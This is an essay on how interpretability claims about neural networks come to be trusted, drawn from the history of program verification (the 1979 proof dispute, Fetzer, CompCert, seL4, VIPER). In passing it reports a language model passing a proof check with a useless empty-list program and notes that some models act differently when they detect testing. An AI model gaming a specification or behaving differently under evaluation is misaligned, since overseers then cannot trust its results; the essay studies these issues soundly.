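# Formal criteria and social consensus in interpretability: lessons from the history of program verification

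## What it takes for a technical claim to be believed

Program verification is mathematically proving that a program or chip design meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system should do. Interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its behaviour. John McCarthy, Edsger Dijkstra and other computer scientists campaigned for proofs of programs in the 1960s, and by the late 1970s their colleagues were disputing the value of such proofs. Interpretability took its present form around 2020, and a similar dispute has arisen there.

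In both program verification and interpretability, specialists make claims that most of the people who depend on them cannot check. In a 2002 American Scientist review of the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's history of machine proof, Brian Hayes identified a recurring question in the book, which is whether a proof is an exercise in deductive logic or a social process by which people come to agree on what is true. Interpretability researchers now face roughly the same question about explanations of neural networks.

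### A sorting program and its proof

Programmers mostly check their work by running it on test cases. Tests can reveal a bug but can rarely rule one out, because there are too many possible inputs to try. A proof covers every input. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) distinguish four parts: the documentation describes in ordinary language what people want, the specification restates that in a formal language, the code performs the task, and the proof shows that the code meets the specification. Each step in a formal proof follows by a fixed rule, and a proof assistant such as Lean is software that helps to build the proof and checks every step.

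Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts numbers, and specifies that it must return a list in order for every input. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers out of order. The proof is very short and correct, even though the program is useless.

*Specifications in Practice*, a chapter of a programming course taught in Lean, fixes the specification by requiring the output to be in order and also to be a permutation of the input, with the same items each appearing the same number of times. The permutation condition would not be enough alone either, since a program could meet it by returning its input unchanged. Together the two conditions allow exactly one output for any list of numbers, and the chapter proves that a real sorting program meets both.

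Bursuc and colleagues ran into this problem in practice when they asked language models to write programs along with proofs that the programs met given specifications. One task was to sort a list and remove the duplicates. Its specification required that a number appear in the output exactly when it appears in the input and occurs once in the output. One model's program always returned an empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. The specification had grouped its conditions wrongly. When the output is empty, "appears in the output" and "occurs once in the output" are both false for every number, so the two sides of the requirement always agree. Whoever wrote the specification presumably meant to require that every input number appear and, separately, that none appear twice. The task file included an example with the right answer, but only in a comment, which a proof checker ignores.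 When the researchers read through a sample of successful results by hand, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language.

The specification gap is the difference between what a formal statement means and what people wanted it to mean. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) use an argument from the philosopher James Fetzer to explain why no proof can close this gap. A machine can only compare formal things, so before it can check that a formal statement captures an informal wish, somebody must write the wish down formally. The same question then arises about whether the new statement captures the wish. The regress ends only when a person reads some formal statement and judges that it means the right thing.

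People can narrow the gap, as they did by adding the permutation condition. Running the program on a single list would also have exposed the empty-list answer. But only someone who knows what sorting is for would think of the condition or recognise the bad answer.

### What an explanation of a network asserts

Unlike a sorting program, a neural network has no author who meant something by each part. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes networks as grown rather than built, because training adjusts a vast collection of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody writes a blueprint for how the task should get done. After training, researchers can read every one of those numbers exactly and change any of them, but they still do not know how the network does the task.

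A model's outputs are limited evidence of how it works. Two networks can give identical answers on a test but compute them differently, and one may rely on a shortcut that fails as soon as conditions change. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives this as one reason to study a model's internals. Another is that some models recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

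Interpretability researchers study a network's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes an input. Single units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept, such as the colour blue or the refusal of a request, and that changes the network's behaviour in the matching way when researchers strengthen or suppress it. A circuit is a set of internal components, and the connections between them, that researchers believe carries out a particular behaviour.

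In one small example from the survey, a language model is given the sequence A B C A B and should predict C, because C followed B the last time. Researchers traced this behavior in a two-layer network to two kinds of attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text. A "previous-token head" records at each position which item came just before it, so the position holding C also contains information about B. When the network reaches the second B, an "induction head" uses that information to find the position holding C and makes the network more likely to predict C.

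The claim that these heads complete repeated sequences has three parts. The circuit they form should be necessary, so disabling the heads should make the behaviour worse. It should also be sufficient, so the behaviour should survive when researchers keep the heads and replace everything else with values from an unrelated input. Finally, each head should do the job the explanation assigns to it. Researchers test each part by intervening on the network, for instance by activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically account for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

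The last assertion, about the job each part does, is the hardest to make precise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that produces the same outputs as the network from one that goes through the same internal steps. For example, insertion sort places items one at a time into a growing list, while merge sort splits the list and recombines the sorted halves, but both return the same answer on every input. The claim that a network runs insertion sort could therefore predict all its outputs and still be false. Interpretability researchers use "faithfulness" for both kinds of match, so a faithfulness score means little without knowing which test produced it.

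The order of work also differs between the fields. A verifier starts with a specification and checks whether the program meets it, while an interpretability researcher starts with a finished network and writes the description afterwards, with no designer's intention to compare it against. Interpretability researchers can't simply switch to proofs either, because according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), formally verifying any non-trivial property of a large, general AI system would take far more understanding than current methods provide.

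### Criterion and consensus

One thing that might make an explanation believable is a formal validation criterion, a test that researchers fix in advance and that anyone can apply with the same result. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, argues for fixing the test early. If a claim misses a numerical threshold that its proponents set before the analysis, everyone can see how it failed, and the proponents cannot quietly reword it into a weaker claim that happens to be true.

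The other is social consensus, meaning acceptance reached through reading, criticism, replication, use and the standing of those who vouch for a claim. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematics itself owes its reliability to such a process. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes a case from interpretability in which two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a network. A third paper, in 2025, found that both were partly right and that their experimental methods had made them impossible to compare. The community resolved the contradiction, but it took a couple of years, and anyone who relied on either account in the meantime would have had no warning from peer review.

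Criterion and consensus are hard to treat as rivals when one looks closely at any actual criterion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) proposes a criterion for explanations that companies might file with a regulator. The study used GPT-2 small, an old and small language model, on one task, completing a sentence with the right person's name. It varied seven choices that an analyst has to make when looking for a circuit, such as how to disable a component and how to score the effect, using only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most and how widely the contributions are spread.

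The criterion is a single inequality. Let π* be the share of combinations that lead to the most common statement, and let α be the disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. The evidence is fit to file if

π* ≥ 1 − α.

Mahale set α at 5, 10 and 20% before running the experiment, so the most common statement needed a share of at least 80%, but it got 41.1%. Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The experiment covered only one small model and one task, so it can't show how explanations of much larger models would fare. But the test is fully formal, and anyone who applies it to the same data will get the same result.

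Yet people had to make several decisions before the arithmetic could start. They chose the tolerance, based on what an assessment body would plausibly accept, and the seven things to vary. They wrote the rule that turns circuits into statements, which Mahale calls the most attackable choice in the paper. Such decisions can change the result. The study also tried a cruder rule, meant for people affected by a system's decisions, with only two possible statements. The more common statement had a share of 72.9%, which fails at a tolerance of 20% but would have passed with a regulator who accepted 30%. No calculation shows which tolerance is right, so a community of users has to settle on one. Otherwise, the criterion is just one researcher's proposal.

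Social consensus can also produce formal criteria, since a community that argues long enough tends to write its conclusions down as rules. Lan and colleagues want to encourage this deliberately, through a public platform where researchers post replications and criticisms and gradually turn good practices into guidelines that an auditor can apply. One such guideline is that a method should also be tested on a random network, to make sure it finds nothing there. They add that passing the guidelines should never count as the definitive mark of a good study. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) offers a scorecard of this kind, rating four common families of interpretability methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None of the four meets all three standards, and five of the twelve ratings are "maybe", which leaves a good deal to the reader's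 judgement.

A proof that passes a machine check still has to convince someone. Kallel and El Louadi divide the checking of a proof among a machine, which can confirm that each step follows; an expert, who judges whether the formal statement means what people intended; and a community, which decides over time whether the result matters. Even if the machine check is perfectly reliable, the expert and the community still have to make their own judgements.

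### Who has to believe it

AI labs, auditors and regulators will decide whether interpretability matters outside research. Each can believe a false explanation or reject a true one, though the consequences differ.

A lab that trusts a false explanation may release a model with a dangerous behaviour that the explanation seemed to rule out. If the lab dismisses a true explanation, it ignores a warning or spends months looking for a fault its own researchers had already found. Labs at least have the model and can rerun the experiment.

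Auditors sell a judgement that other people rely on. As Mahale puts it, "An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion." In that study, the two most common statements attributed the same behaviour to the early layers and the late layers of the network, with 41.1% and 28.5% of the combinations respectively. Two competent auditors could have signed these contradictory findings in good faith, and a client who compared them would have had reason to doubt both. An auditor who rejects all evidence about a network's internals avoids that problem but has to rely on testing behaviour, and so may miss things a model does only when it is not being tested.

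Regulators are further from the evidence. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation of the system's general logic, and it gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to a meaningful explanation of the system's role. If officials accept a false account, the filing may satisfy the law even though someone refused a loan, for example, gets a reason that had nothing to do with the refusal. If officials accept no account at all, sound methods go unused. Lan and colleagues think this is already happening in medical AI and autonomous systems, because the people responsible have no way to certify a finding.

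All three groups must also consider the incentives of the people who produce explanations. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers often show that their results are understandable but give less attention to whether the results match the network, which "rewards explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful". Outsiders have difficulty judging whether a persuasive explanation is also faithful.

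Interpretability standards could win acceptance among labs, auditors and regulators through formal criteria, consensus, or a mixture that may differ from group to group. The history of program verification may offer hints, because its practitioners have spent some fifty years trying to persuade customers, certifiers, manufacturers and mathematicians to rely on proofs, with mixed success.

The history of program verification can suggest an answer for interpretability, but it cannot prove one. A proof about a fixed program stays valid as long as its assumptions hold. An explanation of a network is an experimental finding that may fail on untested inputs, and further training can change the mechanism it describes without visibly changing the network's behaviour. Researchers may therefore have to re-establish trust in an explanation for each new version of a model, which a verifier does not have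 to do for a finished chip design.

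## The dispute of 1979 to 1989 over proofs of programs, and how its predictions fared

In the 1970s, a proof of a program was usually a mathematical argument about a few dozen lines of code. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare had worked out the method in the late 1960s. The prover writes down what must be true of the input and what should be true when the program stops, then shows that the first guarantees the second. Supporters demonstrated the method on small algorithms such as GCD, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and hoped to work up to air-traffic control and missile systems.

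In May 1979, *Communications of the ACM* published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, in which De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that program verification was "bound to fail" because the verifiers had misunderstood the mathematics they were trying to imitate. Perlis had won the first Turing Award, computing's highest honour, while De Millo and Lipton did not yet have tenure.

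### Why anyone believes a theorem

De Millo and colleagues begin by describing how mathematicians come to believe a proof. Someone with a new proof explains it to a colleague at a blackboard. If the colleague finds it plausible, the mathematician circulates a written draft. Referees then read it, and after publication a wider audience does. Readers who believe the proof restate it in their own terms, look for other proofs, generalise the result and use it in their own work. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a law of number theory, and by 1979 mathematicians knew of more than fifty. Each new version makes the original statement more credible, and hardly anyone ever writes out the formal derivation.

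This process is slow and misses some errors. The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found its fatal flaw only eleven years later. De Millo and colleagues readily admitted such failures, but argued that other mathematicians had found the mistakes without using formal logic.

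They also told a story about two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who had calculated the same homotopy group, an algebraic object that records the different ways a sphere can be wrapped around a space. The results contradicted each other, so at least one proof was wrong. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's, though each had a strong reason to look for one. Then a third group produced a proof that agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider its proof.

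De Millo and colleagues concluded that a proof does little by itself to raise confidence in a theorem, and that proofs made up entirely of calculation are not necessarily correct. But the story can also support the other side. Motivated experts read both proofs closely and failed to find what was wrong, apparently because the proofs were long symbolic calculations, in which people, unlike machines, lose their place. W. D. Maurer, a computer scientist at George Washington University who replied to the article at length, blamed the errors on mathematicians' refusal to check their proofs by computer.

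### Why a verification would not earn the same belief

De Millo and colleagues argued that a proof that a program is correct never gets this treatment because nobody wants to read it. They imagined a programmer feeding 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and getting back 20,000 lines of verification. They reprinted one real example, a set of conditions from the proof of a Fourier transform program, and remarked, "This is not what we would call pleasant reading." In their view, a verification is long but shallow, so readers learn nothing from it that they could use elsewhere. Readers cannot restate or generalise it, so they can only take it on faith or ignore it.

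Another objection was the specification gap. The step from informal requirements to a formal program must itself be informal, and De Millo and colleagues were surprised that anyone disputed this. They also argued that checking a program against a specification is useful only if people wrote the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, its developers change either the program or the specification to fit the other, and after enough rounds the two may share the same mistakes. Real specifications are also enormous. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill work and one for downhill.

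The verifiers' best hope was to prove small components correct and combine the results. De Millo and colleagues accepted that people could prove small algorithms correct, but denied that large systems are made of small algorithms. They cited an estimate that more than half the code in a production system deals with user interfaces and error messages. The specification of such a system may change daily, and changing one line can break the whole system. They saw no reason to think that a verification would survive such changes, or that many small verifications would add up to a large one.

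Finally, they thought that successful verification would be dangerous. When a verifier prints "VERIFIED", the programmer learns that the program matches its specification, but not how it will behave outside the conditions the specification assumed. Designers who are sure that a system cannot fail tend to remove the safeguards that would limit the damage if it did. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect and thought it had already begun. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

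The article predicted that the message would never read "VERIFIED" for a real program, because any sufficiently large human artefact has flaws. It recommended that programmers aim for reliability rather than perfection, as engineers do with bridges.

Forty-odd years later, these arguments have to be judged in different ways. The claims about dullness and scale are predictions about what people and machines will be able to do, so later work could refute them. The claim about informal requirements is a point of logic.

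### The replies

The article delighted many readers. One manager wrote that it was the first he had enjoyed in Communications of the ACM since joining the society in 1973. The magazine printed his letter in November 1979 in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, along with nearly ten pages of argument on both sides.

Leslie Lamport, then at the research institute SRI, noticed that the issue containing the attack had also printed the society's policy on publishing programs. The policy set rules for indentation and comments but did not require any argument that the program worked. Lamport's *Letter to the Editor* (1979) compared programmers who rely on tests to geometers before Euclid, who could only try a theorem on a few diagrams, and disagreed that theorems should be "decided by a general election". Lamport later explained that the letter was a plea to change the policy, but that nobody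 seemed to notice this. Lamport also credited De Millo and colleagues with some excellent observations, but complained that they had compared a sensible engineering approach without verification with a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in, while conceding that there had been quite a few such supporters.

Maurer answered the article quotation by quotation. The article claimed that nobody would run down a hall to tell a friend about a verification, and Maurer replied with a real counterexample. A colleague could not work out why a certain program for sorting 100 numbers ever stops. The program keeps a position I, starting at 1, and compares the number there with the next one. If the two are in order, it moves forward one place. If they are not, it swaps them and moves back one place, or forward if it is already at the start. It finishes when I reaches 100.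 Because I can move back as well as forward, it is not obvious that it ever reaches 100.

Maurer was about a mile down the interstate when the answer came, and turned round to deliver it. Let U be the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order, and consider the quantity

2U − I + 99.

When the program moves forward without swapping, I rises by 1 and U stays the same, so the quantity falls by 1. A swap corrects the order of exactly one pair, which lowers 2U by 2. If the program then steps back, the quantity rises by 1, for a net fall of 1. At the start of the list, the program moves forward after a swap instead, and the net fall is 3. Because the quantity is a whole number that falls on every pass and cannot go below zero while the program is running, the program must stop.

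De Millo and colleagues replied that this proved their point. Maurer could think about the problem in the car because the program was eleven lines long and interesting, and they doubted that anyone would do the same for a report writer buried in a company's accounting software. Their reply seems right about Maurer's example, which showed that some verifications can be shared and enjoyed but gave little evidence about accounting software.

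Maurer also hoped that programmers would come to trust verifiers as they had come to trust compilers, and this reply has lasted better. Programmers once translated their programs into machine instructions by hand, and some resisted when compilers began to do it automatically. The compilers' output was long and tedious, and nobody reads it now because people trust the compiler. On scale, Maurer pointed out that each subroutine, a self-contained part of a program, has its own stated conditions for input and output. Once someone has proved a subroutine, the proof of the main program can rely on those conditions without re-examining the subroutine. A program with n subroutines then needs n + 1 proofs, and a careful change to one part leaves most of the other proofs valid.

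Maurer offered to prove a two-page check-writing program correct for about $10,000, but admitted that this was not cost-effective. Richard Hill, who worked on statistical software in Switzerland, doubted that even a cheap proof would help much. He would rather have "a program with two bugs now than a perfect program next year". He cited a survey of 69 organisations in which staff spent 48% of their hours maintaining and enhancing existing software. Only 17% of that time went on emergency fixes and routine debugging, while far more went on changes that users had asked for.

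Edsger Dijkstra had already replied to the paper's 1977 conference version. His reply, *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, called it "very ugly" and objected above all to its caricature of what a proof looks like. The conference paper had suggested that one line of program needs 66 lines of proof. Dijkstra answered that mathematicians should arrange their arguments to avoid unnecessary formal manipulation, and look for theorems that have concise proofs. He saw no reason to suppose that the theorems programmers need are among the simple statements that have only impossibly long proofs. He considered a formal proof, done with taste, the most concise way to capture an understanding and pass it on. Scientists in the field were already exchanging and judging such proofs.

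Dijkstra therefore agreed with De Millo and colleagues that long formal proofs are unconvincing and that a proof has to persuade a human reader. They disagreed about whether proofs of programs could be short enough to do that. Maurer, unlike them, expected people to trust proofs they would never read.

In their response to the letters, De Millo and colleagues challenged the verifiers by writing that there was "absolutely no objective evidence" that verification worked as well as even unsystematic testing. They complained, fairly in 1979, that the only evidence was the testimony of the verifiers themselves, who had a stake in the matter.

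### Fetzer and the physical machine

The dispute resumed nine years later, when the same magazine published the philosopher James Fetzer's *Program Verification* (1988). Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues had reached roughly the right conclusion for the wrong reason. He accepted formal proof and regarded the arguments in mathematics journals as sketches of formal proofs. But he argued that pure deduction can settle only the properties of an algorithm, which is an abstract structure. A program running on a computer is a physical process, and people can learn how it behaves only from experience. A proof may establish that an algorithm adds two numbers correctly, but it cannot establish that the chip will not overheat. Fetzer therefore concluded that complete reliability was "not even a theoretical possibility".

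Ten researchers, among them David Gries, Nancy Leveson and Peter Neumann, responded in March 1989 with a letter that the magazine printed under the heading *Editorial Process Verification*. They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused the editors of neglecting their duty by publishing it. Their main objection was that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since verification researchers did not claim to guarantee the behaviour of hardware. They cited Avra Cohn's report on VIPER, a microprocessor whose makers sold it as proved, as an example of care about the limits of verification. They also warned that Fetzer's argument, if it worked, would count against most of theoretical computer science.

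Fetzer replied that the ten researchers were behaving like "religious zealots and ideological fanatics". He denied having called verification useless, and said he had claimed only that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it guarantees performance. Peter Denning, the editor in chief, disclosed that four well-known computer scientists had reviewed Fetzer's article and that it went through four rounds of revision. Denning printed the researchers' letter in full, partly as a reminder that the society did not condone personal attacks.

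The view Fetzer attacked was partly a straw man. Hoare had written in 1969 that programming is an exact science, because pure deduction can in principle reveal every consequence of running a program "in any given environment". When the logician Jon Barwise quoted this passage without those last words, the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to correct the omission. The missing words weaken the claim, because they leave room for a faulty environment. But *Mathematical checking of programs (quoting Tony Hoare)* (henry, 1986), a message to an online forum, quotes Hoare as calling proof "technically, a completely reliable method" of ensuring that programs are correct, before he qualifies the claim. An outsider could reasonably have formed the impression that Fetzer attacked.

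Later in 1989, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise tried to separate the questions. Mathematicians who study something physical build a model of it and prove theorems about the model. Those theorems apply to the physical thing only to the extent that the model fits it. Barwise called the mistake of treating a model and the thing it represents as the same the "Fallacy of Identification", and thought that both sides made it. Verifiers were often unclear whether their theorems concerned a machine or a model of a machine. Fetzer treated the logician's definition of a formal proof as if it were what mathematicians mean by a proof, but that definition is also only a model of what they mean.

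On this view, Fetzer was right about the limits of program verification, but all applied mathematics has the same limits. People still calculate satellite orbits, even though a proof cannot guarantee where a satellite will be. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most, since people build the machines and know how they work.

Barwise worried more that a proof of program correctness shows that a program carries out a given algorithm, but not that the algorithm is the right one for the job. Showing that would require a model of everything around the computer, including the people who use it, what they believe about the program and what they will try to do with it. Barwise wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. Many faults in working software arise because nobody foresaw a situation, and a proof of the program would not remove them.

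Barwise's distinction applies to interpretability with little change. An explanation of a neural network is a model of the network, and a result about the explanation is informative about the network only if the explanation fits it. Interpretability researchers have no design specification to consult, so they have to establish the fit by experiment.

### Two verified systems

The boldest prediction of 1979 was that nobody would ever verify a system large and flexible enough to do a real task, but two projects had done so by 2009.

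CompCert is a compiler that translates C into machine instructions. Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote it and used the proof assistant Coq to prove that the instructions it produces behave as the original C program requires. Leroy reported in 2009 that the work took about three person-years and came to 42,000 lines. About 14% of those lines were the compiler itself, 10% defined what C programs and machine instructions mean, and the remaining three quarters were proof.

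seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what every other program may do. Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia proved in 2009 that its roughly 8,700 lines of C meet a formal specification. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. It took about 20 person-years, including work on tools and methods that others could reuse, while designing and writing the kernel had taken little more than two. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of low-level code all worked correctly.

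In the caricature that annoyed Dijkstra, the imagined verifier of 1979 produced about 67 lines of proof for each line of program. seL4 needed about 23, and CompCert between five and six. De Millo and colleagues exaggerated, but they were closer to the truth than Dijkstra's hopes for concise proofs would suggest. Both proofs are long, and presumably very few people have read either one from beginning to end.

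It was a mistake to think that people had to check the proofs themselves. A proof assistant checks each step, so people need to trust only the assistant. One of the letter writers of 1979 had asked who would believe a verifier that had verified itself. Designers of proof assistants partly answer this by giving the final check to a small core program that many people can examine and that every user relies on.

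Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, identify a related error. De Millo and colleagues had stressed how long a proof becomes when derived from first principles, citing an estimate of two thousand pages for a single conjecture of Ramanujan's even when the derivation starts from set theory and elementary analysis. But a proof assistant can reuse theorems it has already checked, just as Maurer's main program could rely on its subroutines, so it does not need to return to first principles each time. By 2009 researchers had used proof assistants to check several well-known results, with proofs of between 30,000 and 75,000 lines. One was the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved in 1976 by using a computer to work through far more cases than a person could check. Some mathematicians remained uneasy about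 that proof. In Georges Gonthier's later version, a proof assistant checked the computations along with the rest of the argument.

A community also formed around verification, which De Millo and colleagues had said could not happen. They reasoned that nobody would read anyone else's verification because no verification has any bearing on another. But people who use proof assistants build on shared libraries of checked results, much as mathematicians cite one another's theorems. Asperti and colleagues accept that proof and programming are social activities, but see no conflict between that and formal checking. They suggest that proofs have always served both to certify that a statement is true and to explain why. A machine can take over the certifying and leave the explaining to people.

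### An outside test

None of this answers the demand for objective evidence that verification works as well as testing. The best answer came in 2011 from Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr at the University of Utah, who were testing compilers rather than verifying them. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had compiled the program incorrectly. The method needs no specification of what the random program should do, and it tests a verified compiler in the same way as any other.

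Csmith found more than 325 errors, with some in every compiler the group tried. Most were in compilers that many programmers had used and tested for years. CompCert had errors too, but only outside the part the proof covered. A reader's comment on Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, quotes the group's conclusion. CompCert had none of the errors they had found in the middle stages of all the other compilers, and by early 2011 its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a case of wrong code, after about six years of processor time.

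One of the faults, found by a random test, was that CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. The proof was valid, but the formal description of the processor had left out the limit because its writers expected the next program in the chain to catch such cases, and it did catch this one. The fault is an example of Barwise's gap between model and machine.

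This was only one study of one compiler, and a compiler is an unusually favourable case because experts can write down what a C program means and any two compilers can be compared. No such test exists for a payroll system. Still, the study gave people who could not read Coq a reason to believe in CompCert's proof, and it came from outsiders who had nothing to gain from a good result.

### How much software needed a proof

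Showing that people can verify a real system does not show that they should. In 1996, long before CompCert, Hoare argued in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* that software had become reliable because companies did what other engineers do. They reviewed designs, tested heavily, fixed errors in products already in use and built in extra checks. Proof had played only a small direct part, though Hoare thought the theory behind it had improved how people design programs.

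*I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (Bill, 2021) quotes Hoare recalling that researchers in the 1980s had expected programmers to welcome formal methods with gratitude, and adding, "I was the most mistaken among them". Hoare said that programs had become very large and very critical, but that when things had gone wrong, it was nearly always because someone had misjudged the requirements or managed the project badly. Hill had reported much the same from Switzerland in 1979.

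This strongly supports the prediction by De Millo and colleagues that economics and deadlines would outweigh verifiability. Cook (2018) defends the same position in *Software quality*, arguing that although a single bug destroyed a space probe worth $300 million, such cases are rare and most bugs do little harm. But this argument assumes that bugs do their damage by accident, whereas an attacker looks for the rare input that ordinary users never enter. In a commentary on Hoare's essay, Regehr pointed out that security has become the great weakness of software since 1996, and he knew of no better solution than full verification of security properties. For a kernel such as seL4, whose job is to keep other programs apart, twenty person-years of effort may be justified.

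The 1979 article may also have helped cause the failure it predicted. According to Bill's account of the 2021 discussion, in which both De Millo and Lipton took part, the article reduced funding for verification and discouraged students from entering the field. A verification researcher complained in the comments that people had lost their jobs because of it, and Bill granted that it might have been a self-fulfilling prophecy. Vardi also wrote in his January 2010 editorial, *More Debate, Please!*, that the article had led many computer scientists to regard the field as futile. The slow progress of the following decades is therefore poor evidence that the article was right, since some people who might have sped it up had gone elsewhere.

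Lipton has not retracted much. Lipton (2010), in *Why Do We Need Cyber-Security?*, responded sarcastically to Vardi's editorial, asking why the United States needed a cybersecurity chief if verification worked. In the milder blog post of 2019, Lipton admits to "mixed feelings" about the paper and restates its main idea, that a proof should explain why something is true and help people prove other things. The post quotes Harry Lewis of Harvard, who observed that verification had become common for hardware designs but was still rare for large software systems. Lipton (2022), in *Discussion About Proving*, reduces the case to two claims: that a statement of a real system's correctness is terribly complex and full of special cases, and that mathematical proof is not suited to such statements.

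The first of these claims has held up well. The second is true of proofs that people write and read, but proof assistants handle thousands of dull cases easily. Using them took a great deal of skilled labour. Asperti and colleagues cite estimates from 2008 and 2009 that formalising one page of a mathematics textbook took a week's work. That obstacle has shrunk now that AI systems can write long machine-checked proofs, as they did in 2026. The objection about change has weakened less. Klein's team found that small local changes to seL4 took little work to prove again, while a new feature that affected many parts of the kernel took far more work than the amount of code would suggest.

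De Millo and colleagues were right about the specification in 1979, and no later proof has changed that. At the 2021 discussion, Lipton described showing that a program met its specification, which turned out to be a statement that any program would meet. "Who proves that the specification is correct?" Lipton asked in 2019. People have to read it and decide, and they may well disagree or miss something. But they now have much less to read. In CompCert, the definitions that a sceptic would need to study make up about a tenth of the 42,000 lines, and the forgotten limit on PowerPC numbers was in that tenth.

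## VIPER, the microprocessor sold as proved

The ten researchers who attacked Fetzer in 1989 cited Avra Cohn's work on VIPER as an example of care about the limits of proof. By then companies were advertising VIPER chips as mathematically proved, and Cohn was warning people not to accept the advertisements uncritically. The disagreement led to a lawsuit in which a judge might have had to decide what a mathematical proof is.

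VIPER stands for "verifiable integrated processor for enhanced reliability". John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed it in the mid-1980s at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern, England. They intended it for aircraft, nuclear reactors and weapons. In *The VIPER Microprocessor*, Kershaw (1987) wrote that exhaustively testing even the simplest microprocessor would take billions of years, and he doubted that anyone had ever fully specified a computer in general use.

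The team therefore kept the chip simple enough to reason about. Outside devices could not interrupt a running program. Each extra flag, a single bit that records a fact about the last result, doubles the effort of verifying a program, so VIPER had only one, while conventional processors had six or more. When a sum was too large to fit in 32 bits, VIPER normally stopped and signalled an error so that a backup could take over, whereas most processors set a flag and carried on.

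### Four descriptions of one chip

The designers described VIPER at four levels of increasing detail. They hoped to prove that each level correctly implemented the one above, because a single proof from top to bottom was beyond the methods of the time.

The top level describes what a programmer sees. A function called NEXT gives the effect of carrying out one instruction:

NEXT(ram, p, a, x, y, b, stop) = (ram′, p′, a′, x′, y′, b′, stop′).

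Here ram is the contents of memory, p is the address of the next instruction, and a, x and y are registers, which hold the numbers the processor is working on. The symbol b is the flag, and stop records whether the processor has halted. The marked symbols on the right are the new values.

At this level, adding a number to register a is a single step. The next level down, the major-state machine, splits that step into phases such as fetching the instruction, reading memory and doing the arithmetic. The block model shows the processor's main parts, such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit, and the data that passes between them on each clock tick. The lowest level lists the individual logic gates.

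NEXT leaves out some of what a real VIPER does. An operator can reset the chip from outside, which clears its registers, and the chip stops if memory fails to reply within 63 clock ticks. The top-level specification describes neither behaviour, so a proof that the chip meets it could not show that the chip resets or times out properly. The specification also leaves out electrical properties and detailed timing.

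### What Cohn proved

Cullyer spent three weeks on a pencil-and-paper proof that the major-state machine implements the top level. RSRE then paid the University of Cambridge to check the upper levels by machine, and Cohn did the work in HOL, a proof assistant developed there. *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* reported her first result in 1987. That proof took six months and more than a million elementary inferences.

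The machine proof showed that Cullyer's proof was wrong. The designers' major-state machine checked whether the previous instruction was illegal, when it should have checked the one just fetched. The top-level specification also contained a mistake, which Pygott (1990) explained in *Formal Specification of the VIPER Microprocessor in HOL*. If an instruction was to jump to an illegal address when b was true, the processor always stopped under the top-level specification, but under the major-state machine it stopped only if b was true. The designers had intended the second behaviour, so they changed the specification to match the implementation. De Millo and colleagues had complained in 1979 that developers adjust whichever of the two is wrong until they agree. In this case the adjustment was probably right, but only the designers could confirm that.

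Even the corrected proof showed less than its title suggests. Both levels use the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so Cohn never had to work out what the unit does. If the designers had mistakenly specified a unit that made 2 + 2 equal 5, the proof would still have succeeded.

The block model does describe the arithmetic, but the designers had supplied it partly as formulas and partly as a drawing. Cohn had to turn it into a single formal description, guessing in places from line names and notes in the text. In her first version she swapped two line names, derived plausible-looking results from it, and noticed the mistake only later, while looking through the description unsystematically. HOL could not have detected the mistake, because there was no formal original to compare her version with.

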